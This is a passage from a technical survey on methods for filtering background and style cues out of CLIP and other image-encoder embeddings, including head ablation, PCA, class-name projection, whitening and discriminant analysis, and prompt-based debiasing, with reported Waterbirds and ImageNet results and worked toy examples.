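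Some attention heads have a clear theme. The top descriptions for one head are about colour (charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrops and red), those for another are about texture (pointillism, woven baskets and houndstooth patterns), and those for a third are about places (urban parks, home interiors and subway stations). One head in the last layer has a theme close to style in the everyday sense, with descriptions of museum photographs, surreal digital collages and vintage magazine clippings. When Gandelsman and colleagues searched for similar images using only a colour head or a counting head, the results matched the query in colour or in the number of objects, respectively.

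### Removing the location heads

To test whether such heads cause errors on Waterbirds, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the heads whose descriptions concerned places and replaced their contributions with averages. This required no training or labelled bird images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% for the larger ViT-H/14.

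As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The control scores were 57.7%, 52.3% and 37.0%, respectively. Part of the improvement for the two smaller models could therefore come from disturbing the balance between the two prompts, although keeping the best of five runs inflates the control's score.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, chose the components by a score instead of reading descriptions. They embedded seven place words, such as "beach" and "forest", and measured how closely each component's contribution followed the whole embedding within the subspace spanned by these words. They then took the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average. They also rebuilt Waterbirds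 without background scenes that already contained birds.

The accuracies for each group show what the removals did to CLIP.

| Group | ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% → 92.1% | 92.0% → 81.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 66.2% → 77.8% | 50.7% → 74.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.7% → 72.9% | 53.4% → 74.4% |
| Landbirds on land | 94.8% → 94.9% | 94.8% → 85.7% |

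In the first experiment, removal roughly halves the difference that background makes to accuracy, from 27 to 14 points for waterbirds and from 47 to 22 for landbirds. Accuracy for birds on their usual background barely falls. The second removal cuts the difference more, from 41 points to 7 for waterbirds and from 41 to 11 for landbirds, but it also lowers accuracy by 9 to 11 points on the usual backgrounds, where the scene had been helping. The two experiments use different encoders and datasets, so comparing them doesn't show which selection method is better.

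### Other encoders

Networks without a text encoder need one more step, because their components' contributions cannot be compared with text directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained linear maps from each component's contribution into CLIP's embedding space, and kept the maps close to rotations so that strong properties stay strong. They used the maps only to choose ten components, and averaging out those components raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for every encoder.

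| Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |

DINO learns from images alone and gained 11 points, so location-related components are not unique to models trained with captions. CLIP started lowest and gained the most, which fits its greater sensitivity to surroundings on UrbanCars.

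Some encoders divide properties among their components more neatly than others. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that single components in MaxViT and Swin respond only weakly to any property, though several together can encode it well. Networks trained on ImageNet also tend to encode the same property in many components. Listing one role per head would be misleading for these encoders.

### Locate-Then-Correct

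Labelling heads by hand is slow, and the descriptions are often inconclusive. Locate-Then-Correct, the method of Yeo and colleagues, finds the heads from CLIP's own mistakes. It uses only images whose background contradicts the class, such as waterbirds on land, and works as follows:

1. For each image, find the head that contributes most to the difference between the two class scores.
2. Compare images that CLIP gets wrong with images that it gets right. Heads that dominate more often in the errors count as spurious, and those that dominate more often in the correct answers count as class heads.
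3. Replace the contributions of the spurious heads with their averages.
4. Ask a language model for visual differences between the classes, turn each into a direction using CLIP's text encoder, and double the class heads' contribution along it.

The first two steps need labels for both class and background, though a version that used CLIP's own guesses at the groups did about as well for the two larger models. The table lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

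| Change to the encoder | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Average out heads labelled with TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Average out the spurious heads (step 3 only) | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Amplify the class heads (step 4 only) | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Amplify the same directions in the whole embedding | 45.6% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both steps | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
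| Both steps on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from amplifying class information rather than removing the background. For ViT-L/14, removal alone adds 7 points and amplification alone adds 28. The 7-point gain is still considerable, because the method removed just one of the 64 late heads and amplified two. But the full method's 74.6% is weak evidence of how completely one can remove the background.

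Amplifying these directions in two heads of ViT-L/14 raises worst-group accuracy to 72.9%, but amplifying them in the whole embedding does almost nothing. In the whole embedding, they evidently also pick up contributions from heads that respond to the scene. Class information is thus easier to isolate before the network adds the heads' outputs together.

The benefit hardly carries over to natural photographs. Yeo and colleagues took the spurious heads found on Waterbirds and tested the same corrections on the hard photographs in CounterAnimal, where the model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points for the three models, while averaging out the heads labelled with TextSpan lowered it by 2.2, 3.6 and 1.3 points. Background that misleads a model choosing between two kinds of pasted bird can help it narrow down 1,000 classes. Background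 also explains only part of the errors on CounterAnimal, so removing it could not have fixed them all.

### Heads with several roles

Yeo and colleagues also looked for heads that help CLIP name the background, and found a different head from the one behind the bird errors. Averaging out the background head made CLIP much worse at telling land from water. Averaging out the error-related head did less damage to that task, and barely affected a harder one in which CLIP had to name both the bird and the background. They conclude that the error-related head encodes the association between background and class, while the background head encodes the background. This resembles the two cases in the theory, where captions can give a cue its own place in the embedding but can also tie it to the class. But they found no such division for gender in pictures of people at work.

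Many heads have no single theme in TextSpan's output. The top five descriptions for one head include dogs, bridges, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Those for another include old film grain, detailed illustrations, a beach sunset and the numbers 5 and 10. Averaging out the first head to remove skies would also remove information about dogs. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, that their list may lack the right description, or that several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

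*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) therefore divides each head further, using singular value decomposition to split the matrix that determines its output into separate directions. The last four layers of ViT-L/14 have 4,096 of these directions. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the concepts attached to each direction relate to background or location, and the method switches off directions rated 3 or higher. This can remove a head's information about skies while keeping its information about dogs, if the two use different directions.

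Removing exactly the right heads or directions would still leave indirect effects. The formula for the embedding counts only what each head adds directly to the final sum. But each head receives patch vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with information from the surrounding scene, so even a head that mainly encodes the bird may add some background.

Suppose class and background are perpendicular axes, and that a bird head adds (0.30, 0.10) and a location head adds (0.05, 0.40), for a total of (0.35, 0.50). If both heads average zero over the dataset, replacing the location head's output with its average leaves (0.30, 0.10), which removes four-fifths of the background information and a seventh of the class information. An orthogonal projection that removes the background axis leaves (0.35, 0), but only if that axis is known exactly. The projection also needs only the finished embedding,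 while the averaging method needs each head's separate contribution, which can't be recovered from a stored collection of CLIP vectors.

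## Can principal component analysis and whitening filter them out?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common starting point for filtering finished CLIP embeddings. It subtracts the average embedding μ and computes the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions called principal components. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector, and PCA orders the components from largest variance to smallest.

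PCA filters come in two opposite forms. One drops the strongest principal components of the image embeddings, in the hope that they represent style or background. The other keeps only the strongest components of the class-name embeddings, which are meant to capture the differences between classes.

### Dropping the strongest image components

Adding a cat sketch at (−0.4, −0.6, 0.693) to the invented example with three animals shows how dropping components works. The average of the four images is (0, 0, 0.693). Every image is 0.4 from that average along the class axis and 0.6 along the style axis, so the variances are 0.16 for class, 0.36 for style and zero for the shared axis. The style axis has the largest variance, so it is the first component. Dropping it requires no labels, and it makes the two dogs identical while keeping them separate from the two cats.

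If the sizes are swapped, so that class has a variance of 0.36 and style 0.16, the first component is the class axis. The same procedure then deletes class and groups photos with photos, because PCA ranks directions by variance alone.

The first component can also mix class and style. Suppose the original sizes hold, dogs and cats are equally common, and 95% of dogs are photos while 95% of cats are sketches. The first component is then (0.54, 0.84, 0). After we remove it, dog photos and cat sketches, which make up 95% of the collection, are almost indistinguishable, at 0.01 and −0.01 on the remaining axis.

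UrbanCars is close to this case. The similarities Mertia and colleagues measured imply that background and class each account for only about 5% of the variance among the embeddings. Background and class are also correlated in the training set, so a strong component that contains one will probably contain the other.

Dropping components is more likely to work in a collection where one cue clearly dominates. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) plots CLIP embeddings of birds pasted onto scenes, and the images group first by background and then by kind of bird. The plot uses UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to preserve neighbours rather than variance, so it doesn't show which principal component would capture background.

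Even then, the result applies only to that collection. Asperti found that the leading components separated human paintings from AI-generated ones, but points out that they are components of that set of pictures and not of CLIP's embedding space in general, so there is no fixed list of style components to delete from every dataset.

A component also may not correspond to a single concept. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) compared ordinary components of ImageNet embeddings with the same components after a Varimax rotation, which turns the axes until most images score close to zero on most of them. The rotated axes matched coherent groups of images and descriptions much better. Dropping an unrotated component can therefore remove parts of several concepts.

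### Keeping the directions of class names

*ReCLIP* (2023) is an early example of the opposite approach. It finds the relevant directions from the names of the classes in a dataset:

1. Embed the m class names.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find m perpendicular directions, e₁ to eₘ, that span the same subspace as the names.
3. Keep only the part of each image embedding that lies in this subspace.
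4. In a second version, also drop e₁, the direction that the names share most strongly.

Unlike PCA, this decomposition doesn't subtract the average first, so e₁ mostly captures what the class names have in common. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the names had an average similarity of 0.82 to each other, and images had an average similarity of 0.23 to their own class name. Projection raised the similarity between images and their class names to 0.93. Also dropping e₁ lowered it to 0.90 and brought the similarity between names close to zero.

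The increase from 0.23 to 0.93 comes entirely from shortening the image vector. The deleted part is perpendicular to every class-name vector, so the image's inner products with the names stay the same. The projection cuts the image vector to about a quarter of its length (0.23/0.93), discarding about 94% of the squared length. Rescaling then multiplies all the image's scores by the same factor, so its zero-shot label cannot change. The projection matters only when we compare images with each other or also drop e₁.

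One experiment in *ReCLIP* measures this more directly. Each image received the most common predicted label among its nearest neighbours.

| Accuracy | AID (aerial photos) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SUN397 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no neighbours | 68.8% | 95.6% | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| Neighbours in the original space | 72.3% | 93.7% | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Neighbours after projection | 72.8% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 63.1% |
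| Neighbours after also dropping e₁ | 72.4% | 95.8% | 78.2% | 63.3% |

The projection improved the neighbourhoods on all four datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-100. But the neighbours' vote was much better than ordinary zero-shot classification only on the aerial photos. The paper's headline result, an increase from 69.8% to 74.9% over 22 datasets, also reflects fine-tuning both encoders on guessed labels, so it is weak evidence of the projection's effect.

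*SPACE* (Manesco, Jodas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of subspace to adapt a classifier from labelled images in one style to unlabelled images in another. It treats the part of an image embedding inside the class-name subspace as the image's meaning and the remainder as its style. It keeps the remainder and trains the last block of the image encoder and its final linear map so that the remainders from the two styles have similar distributions and the part inside the subspace predicts the class.

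On Office-Home, which has 65 object classes in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, SPACE averaged 83.6% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It was 6 to 11 points ahead when the new images were clip art but 3 to 9 points behind when they were art. SPACE scored below the best earlier method on Office-31 (91.8% against 93.0%) and on VisDA, which goes from rendered 3D models to photographs (87.5% against 90.0%). On VisDA, it scored only 64.5% for cars and 42.4% for trucks. Manesco and colleagues attribute the confusion between cars and trucks to the closeness of the two class names in CLIP's space.

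These results are weak evidence that the projection itself helps. SPACE keeps as many directions as there are classes, so by the argument above, projecting frozen embeddings would leave CLIP's labels unchanged. The benefit must come from the training, and the paper gives no result for the same training without the projection.

### A test without training

Herzog and Wang provide a cleaner test. They use the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes whatever the dataset, subtract the average, and keep the strongest half of the components. For ViT-L/14, that is 384 of 768 directions. The projection is

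$$x'=Q\Lambda Q^\top x$$

where the columns of Q are the components and Λ is a diagonal matrix with ones for those to keep and zeros for the rest. The encoder stays frozen.

The projection raised ViT-L/14's mean average precision in image retrieval from 53.7 to 61.3 across thirteen datasets. Precision improved on every dataset, with gains ranging from 2.9 points on aircraft types to 15.5 on cat and dog breeds. Mistretta and colleagues' method, which converts each query into a made-up word, reached 57.0. The projection's average gain was 5.6 points for SigLIP and 5.8 for SigLIP 2, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether an encoder's training included comparisons between images.

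Herzog and Wang attribute the gain to reduced task ambiguity, since the projection discards properties of the query that the labels ignore. They support this with the small losses on driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day, where the labels describe the surroundings. When they gave the projected embeddings of night-time streets to a captioning model, the captions named the main objects but left out that it was night.

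### What a class-name subspace misses

Keeping only the strongest text components can also remove information about class. *LiteEmbed* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) applied PCA to text embeddings of animals, vehicles and foods. Along the first component, a British Shorthair cat and an SUV were much further apart than two breeds of cat. Differences between similar classes were more prominent along the fourth. So a filter that kept only a few components could separate cats from cars but confuse the breeds.

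Herzog and Wang's filter keeps hundreds of components and had its largest gain on breeds, so half of the directions were evidently enough for breeds. The gain on aircraft may be smaller because ImageNet's class names include more than a hundred dog breeds but only a few kinds of aircraft.

The subspace can also contain unwanted cues. CLIP's text vector for an animal partly reflects the animal's usual surroundings, so a filter that keeps the "cow" direction keeps any pasture cues mixed into it. In the four-animal example, suppose the line between the two class names points along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and so contains some style. Projection onto this line puts the dog sketch at −0.04, on the cats' side, and the cat photo at 0.04, on the dogs' side. The filter reproduces the errors that the prompts would make in zero-shot classification. The papers on these three methods report no results on Waterbirds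 or UrbanCars, where such errors would be easiest to see.

One possible remedy is to choose directions along which the class names vary a lot and other words vary little. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, took nouns as words for objects and adjectives as words for appearance. They embedded about 112,000 nouns, 18,000 adjectives and 11,000 verbs and adverbs. They then kept the leading eigenvectors of

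$$C_{\text{noun}}-C_{\text{adjective}}-C_{\text{verb}}-C_{\text{adverb}}$$

where each C measures how much the words of one kind vary in each direction. The subtraction penalises a direction for variation among adjectives even if nouns vary along it too. They also corrected for the curvature of the sphere on which CLIP's embeddings lie.

With a small CLIP model, plain PCA on the nouns changed zero-shot accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any of fifteen datasets. The version with subtraction improved accuracy on fourteen of them, including ImageNet, from 56.5% to 57.8%. But accuracy on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art, rose only from 50.6% to 50.8%. If the method had worked mainly by removing style, DomainNet should have been among the datasets that gained most. Oldfield and colleagues kept 500 of the 512 directions, so the projection removed only 12.

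### Estimating style from restyled copies

Adjectives are an indirect guide to how style affects an image embedding. A more direct method is to alter the style of an image, embed both versions and take the difference. Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, do this with an algorithm called PISCO. It rests on three assumptions:

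- The embedding is a linear mixture of content and style factors, u = Az, from which one can recover the factors z.
- For each image, one can make a copy in which a chosen style factor is different but the content is the same.
- No style factor is completely determined by the others.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Embed n images and a copy of each image in each of m styles.
2. For each style, fit a linear function that predicts −1 for the originals and +1 for the copies. This function measures the style.
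3. Subtract each original's embedding from its copy's, and put the differences in the rows of a matrix Δ.
4. Put all the embeddings in the rows of a matrix U, and find the k leading eigenvectors of the matrix below. They span the content subspace.

$$\frac{U^\top U}{n(m+1)}-\lambda\,\frac{\Delta^\top\Delta}{mn}$$

The first term rewards directions that carry much of the embeddings' squared length, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises those that change with style. As λ grows without limit, the content subspace becomes perpendicular to every observed change of style. Ngweta and colleagues prove that in this limit, under the three assumptions and with enough images, the coordinates in this subspace contain no style and still determine all the content.

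In the four-animal example, the photos can serve as originals and the sketches as copies. Each copy differs from its original by (0, −1.2, 0), so the penalty falls entirely on the style axis. The matrix gives the shared axis a value of 0.48, the class axis 0.16 and the style axis 0.36 − 1.44λ. If we keep two directions, λ = 0 selects the shared and style axes, but any λ above 0.14 selects the shared and class axes. If style varies more, a larger λ gives the same result. Each copy shows the same animal as its original, so the differences don't include class. The method therefore still works when the original dataset has only dog photos and cat sketches.

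Ngweta and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs and copies made by style transfer. They used a ResNet-50 and MAE, an encoder that learns from images alone by filling in hidden patches. They estimated the content subspace from two styles, a sketch of a dog and a Picasso-like dog. Then, with λ = 1, they trained a classifier on ordinary photographs and tested it on restyled images.

| Test images | ResNet-50, original | ResNet-50, PISCO | MAE, original | MAE, PISCO |
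|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 75.7% | 74.9% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Dog-sketch style | 51.6% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Picasso-dog style | 44.5% | 50.0% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
| Woman-sketch style (not used to fit PISCO) | 47.8% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| Picasso self-portrait style (not used to fit PISCO) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 5.5 points on every style and hardly changed on photographs. The gains on the two unused styles show that the method had learned more than the details of two pictures, although all four styles are similar. But PISCO closed only an eighth to a fifth of the gap between photographs and restyled images. Style transfer may destroy details that no projection can restore, or its effect on the embedding may be far from linear.

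On CIFAR-10, the copies were rotated, blurred or altered in contrast or saturation. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels, PISCO raised accuracy from 67.8% to 73.7% on rotated images and from 62.5% to 68.3% on images with altered contrast. It made no difference on blurred images, to which the embeddings were already fairly insensitive. A strong penalty of λ = 50 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.3% to 82.6%, so the content subspace had lost some class information too.

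These encoders were not CLIP models. The method should apply to CLIP unchanged, since it needs only embeddings, but its assumption of a linear mixture may fit CLIP embeddings better or worse. Removing background cues would require copies that show the same object in a different scene, which are easy to make for datasets built from separate layers, such as UrbanCars, and harder to make for ordinary photographs.

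### Rescaling instead of deleting

A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it. Whitening instead shrinks directions with large variance and stretches those with small variance until the variance is equal in all of them. With the covariance matrix C, the transformation is

$$x'=C^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Whitening is also the first step of independent component analysis. In the four-animal example, whitening (leaving out the shared axis, which has no variance) gives every image coordinates of ±1 for both class and style. The dog photo is now equally far from the dog sketch and the cat photo, so style no longer counts for more than class, but it still counts as much. Real embeddings also have many directions with hardly any variance, and whitening magnifies the noise along them.

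Linear discriminant analysis uses class labels to decide which variation to shrink. It computes two matrices, in which μₖ is the average of class k and Nₖ is its number of images:

$$S_w=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

$$S_b=\sum_k N_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

The within-class scatter S_w measures how images differ from the average of their own class. The between-class scatter S_b measures how the class averages differ from the overall average. The method looks for directions v along which the classes are far apart relative to the spread within them, by maximising

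$$\frac{v^\top S_b\,v}{v^\top S_w\,v}$$

An equivalent procedure is to whiten with S_w instead of C and then run PCA on the class averages. Suppose that half of the dogs and half of the cats are photos, and that individual animals also vary along the class axis, with a variance of 0.04 within each class. Whitening divides the class coordinate by 0.2 and the style coordinate by 0.6. A typical dog photo moves from (0.4, 0.6) to (2, 1), a dog sketch to (2, −1) and a cat photo to (−2, 1). The squared distance from the dog photo to the dog sketch rises from 1.44 to 4, and to the cat photo from 0.64 to 16. Style still separates the dog photo from the dog sketch, but the dog photo is now closer to the dog sketch than to the cat photo.

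With few images, some directions have a small within-class variance only by chance, and dividing by it magnifies noise. Shrinkage reduces this problem by replacing S_w with S_w + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which adds λ to the variance in every direction. The larger λ is, the closer whitening comes to rescaling all directions equally.

Herzog and Wang compared discriminant analysis with ordinary class averages, each with and without the class-name projection. The table shows average accuracy over eleven datasets for ViT-B/16.

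| Labelled images per class | Class averages | With projection | Discriminant analysis | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4% | 50.7% | 43.4% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 69.6% | 74.7% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| 16 | 73.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

With one image per class, there is no within-class scatter to measure, and discriminant analysis does no better than the class averages. With sixteen images per class, discriminant analysis beats the averages by six points, and the projection then adds only 0.1 points. A few labelled images per class therefore seem to provide most of the information that class names do about which directions to ignore. The projection is most useful when labels are very scarce.

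### Koo-Fu CLIP

Suchanek, Janouskova and colleagues (*Koo-Fu CLIP*, 2026) applied this kind of whitening on a much larger scale. They estimated the within-class scatter from frozen ViT-L/14 embeddings of the 1.28 million ImageNet-1K training images. When they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average embedding, whitening raised accuracy from 75.1% to 79.1%. The method has a closed-form solution, so it needs no gradient training.

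The improvement remained after thousands of other classes were added as possible wrong answers. With about 14,000 classes, accuracy on the same test images rose from 57.8% to 60.5%, and with about 19,000 it rose from 42.7% to 46.8%. The best value of λ was 150, but values from 30 to 250 gave almost the same result. At λ = 10,000, accuracy fell to 76.8%, which erased most of the improvement.

After whitening, they also ran PCA on the class averages and kept only the strongest components. This filter resembles the class-name projection, but it finds the class directions from labelled images. Comparing images with class averages was still 78.8% accurate with 256 of the 768 dimensions, and 75.3% accurate with 76, slightly above the original space. Voting by the ten nearest images improved from 79.6% in the original space to 81.0% with all whitened dimensions and 82.4% with 256. Removing the weaker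 directions helped the comparison of individual images but slightly hurt the comparison with class averages, because averaging had already cancelled out much of the within-class variation.

But whitening can badly degrade comparisons with text. Zero-shot accuracy using the best prompts fell from 75.4% to 38.6% with λ = 150, and to 3.8% with λ = 50. Raising λ to 5,000 restored it to 75.8%, but nearest-average accuracy was then only 77.5%. Suchanek and colleagues suspect that the gap between image and text embeddings is the cause. Along directions where images of a class hardly vary, whitening makes even a small systematic difference between images and texts very large. Consistent with this, keeping only the 384 strongest class directions brought zero-shot accuracy back to 72.0% at λ = 150, though they have no precise explanation for that recovery.

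### When the shortcut goes with the class

Discriminant analysis treats variation within a class as a nuisance and variation between class averages as useful. This works for style as long as each class contains the same mix of styles. When style is strongly correlated with class, most of its variation is in the between-class scatter instead of the within-class scatter, so the method treats it as useful.

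In the four-animal example, let p be the share of dogs that are photos and also the share of cats that are sketches. The average style coordinate is 0.6(2p − 1) for dogs and the opposite for cats. The style variance of 0.36 then splits into two parts:

- between classes: 0.36(2p − 1)²
- within classes: 0.36 × 4p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, all of the style variance lies within the classes. At p = 0.95, the level in the training sets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, 81% lies between the classes and 19% within them. The standard deviation of style within a class therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.26. Whitening divides by this standard deviation, so it stretches the style axis by a factor of 3.8 instead of 1.7. It stretches the class axis by a factor of 5 in both cases.

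| Squared distance from a dog photo | To a dog sketch | To a cat photo |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Whitened, 50% of dogs are photos | 4 | 16 |
| Whitened, 95% of dogs are photos | 21 | 16 |

The cat photo is again the nearer neighbour. The ratio that discriminant analysis maximises is 4.3 for the style axis and 4.0 for the class axis, so the method ranks style as the better direction for separating the classes. With two classes, it combines both axes into a single score, with weights of 10 for class and 7.9 for style. The dog sketch scores 10 × 0.4 − 7.9 × 0.6, or −0.7, so the method labels it a cat.

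More images from the same skewed collection wouldn't help, because the error doesn't come from a poor estimate of the scatter. Shrinkage limits how far whitening stretches the style axis, but the class averages still differ in style. The problem wouldn't show up in ImageNet accuracy either, because the training and test photographs come from the same kind of source, so a background that often appears with a class in one usually does in the other. Part of Koo-Fu CLIP's four-point gain could even come from better use of such backgrounds.

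If the shortcut has labels, one can weight every combination of class and shortcut equally when computing the averages and the scatter, which restores the case of p = 0.5. But on Waterbirds, the 56 training images of waterbirds on land would then carry a quarter of the total weight, and 56 images are far too few to estimate variation in 768 dimensions without strong shrinkage.

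## Does projecting out a named background or style direction work?

Whitening requires estimating how embeddings vary in every direction, and 56 images of waterbirds on land are too few for that. Someone who can name the unwanted cue may need only a few vectors, such as one for "water" and one for "land". Projecting out the subspace they span is a common way to debias CLIP.

### The operation

Put the vectors that describe the cue in the columns of a matrix A. For an embedding v, the projection is

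$$P=A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top,\qquad v'=v-Pv$$

Pv is the part of v inside the cue subspace, and v − Pv is perpendicular to every cue vector. With a single cue vector, subtracting Pv is the same deletion as in the three-animal example. The usual last step is to rescale the result to length one.

The simplest way to get cue vectors is to embed prompts such as "This is a picture of a forest." Each embedding also contains a component shared by all descriptions of pictures. Subtracting the embedding of a neutral prompt, or taking the difference between the embeddings of two opposite prompts, reduces this component. If images are labelled for the cue, one can instead average the image embeddings within each group, such as indoor and outdoor pictures.

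Projecting the images has nearly the same effect as projecting the class prompts. P is symmetric, so (v − Pv)·t = v·(t − Pt), and the scores before rescaling are the same. As with *ReCLIP*, rescaling an image can't change its zero-shot label, but rescaling the prompts can, because it multiplies each class's scores by a different factor.

### Pairs of prompts

On Waterbirds, before projection, the landbird prompt was more similar to a description of land (0.75) than to one of water (0.66), and the waterbird prompt was more similar to the description of water (0.70) than to the one of land (0.65). In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) projected the subspace spanned by eight background prompts, including land, forest, ocean and port, out of the class prompts only.

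They also tested on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the unwanted cue is gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| CLIP encoder and dataset | Zero-shot | Projection | Projection with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
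| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |

Plain projection improved results on Waterbirds but worsened them on CelebA. The Waterbirds result for ViT-L/14 looks like a copying error, because its worst-group and average accuracies are identical to those of the ResNet-50 on CelebA.

The calibration step uses pairs of prompts that describe the same class with different cues, such as a landbird in a forest and a landbird in the ocean. After a good projection, the two embeddings in each pair should be nearly the same. Let P₀ = I − P be the plain projection, and let D have one column for each of the n pairs, containing the difference between its two embeddings. The new matrix M minimises

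$$\lVert M-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\lVert MD\rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$M=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}DD^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the pairs differ. Chuang and colleagues set λ to 1,000. If changing the background typically moves an embedding by 0.1 along one of the matrix's principal directions, the inverse divides the embedding's component in that direction by 1 + 1,000 × 0.01, or 11. It doesn't change components in directions where the pairs don't differ.

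Like the restyled copies that Ngweta and colleagues used, each pair keeps the class fixed, so the difference between its two members contains the cue but little information about the class. When Chuang and colleagues left the class names out of the pairs, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result was below that of plain zero-shot classification.

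Calibration lowers overall accuracy. On Waterbirds, plain projection averaged 83.6%, while calibrated projection averaged 80.8% at λ = 200 and 78.7% at λ = 1,000. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0% over the same increase in λ.

### Letting a language model name the cue

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, automated the choice of prompts. Their method, RoboShot, works as follows:

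1. Ask a language model for misleading differences between the classes, and separately for real visual ones. For Waterbirds, the answers might include water and land backgrounds, and long and short beaks.
2. Embed the two sides of each difference and subtract one from the other.
3. Turn the misleading differences into perpendicular directions, and do the same for the real ones.
4. Delete each misleading direction from the image embedding, rescaling after each deletion.
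5. Double the embedding's component along each real direction, then classify as usual.

Using ChatGPT's answers, they obtained the following worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. AltCLIP is a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Deletion only | Amplification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 54.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 29.8% | 45.2% |
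| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | 35.2% | 54.8% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 41.0% |

Deletion accounts for most of the improvement on ViT-B/32 and all of it on AltCLIP. On ViT-L/14, the full method lowered overall accuracy from 88.7% to 79.9%. It failed on ALIGN, where overall accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 50.9%. When Adila and colleagues plotted ALIGN's text embeddings, they couldn't distinguish the misleading directions from the real ones, so deleting the misleading directions also removed much of the real ones.

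Worst-group accuracy also depends on the language model. With ViT-B/32, it was 54.4% using ChatGPT and between 32.4% and 39.9% using LLaMA, GPT-2 or Flan-T5.

There is less evidence on style. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Deletion alone raised worst-group accuracy on PACS by 1.6 points for ViT-B/32 and not at all for ViT-L/14. But the deleted directions may have had little to do with style, because the prompts asked for misleading differences between classes, such as dogs and guitars, rather than between styles.

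### When the cue vector contains class

Adila and colleagues give a small example of an imperfect cue vector. The first coordinate runs from land to water, and the second from waterbird to landbird. A landbird on water is at (0.7, 0.3), and CLIP misclassifies it as a waterbird. Projecting out the slightly wrong direction (0.9, 0.1) moves it to (−0.02, 0.22), which corrects the label but also removes about a quarter of the class component.

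In that example the water vector leans towards landbirds, but it is more likely to lean towards waterbirds, since captions mention waterbirds and water together. Projecting out such a vector, (0.9, −0.1), would increase the class component of the landbird on water to 0.37. But a waterbird on water, at (0.7, −0.3), would keep a class component of only −0.22. If the vector's class part were more than three-sevenths of its background part, the waterbird would end up on the landbirds' side.

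Projecting out a contaminated direction can therefore help images whose background contradicts their class while harming the others. Adila and colleagues observed this on Waterbirds, where projection increased the margin between the correct and the wrong class for birds on a mismatched background and reduced it for birds on their usual background.

More generally, let c be the cosine between the deleted direction and the direction from one class to the other. Deletion reduces the class difference, measured along its original direction, by a fraction c². Deleting the pasture vector, with c = 0.3, removed only 9% of the difference, but the loss is 36% for c = 0.6 and 64% for c = 0.8.

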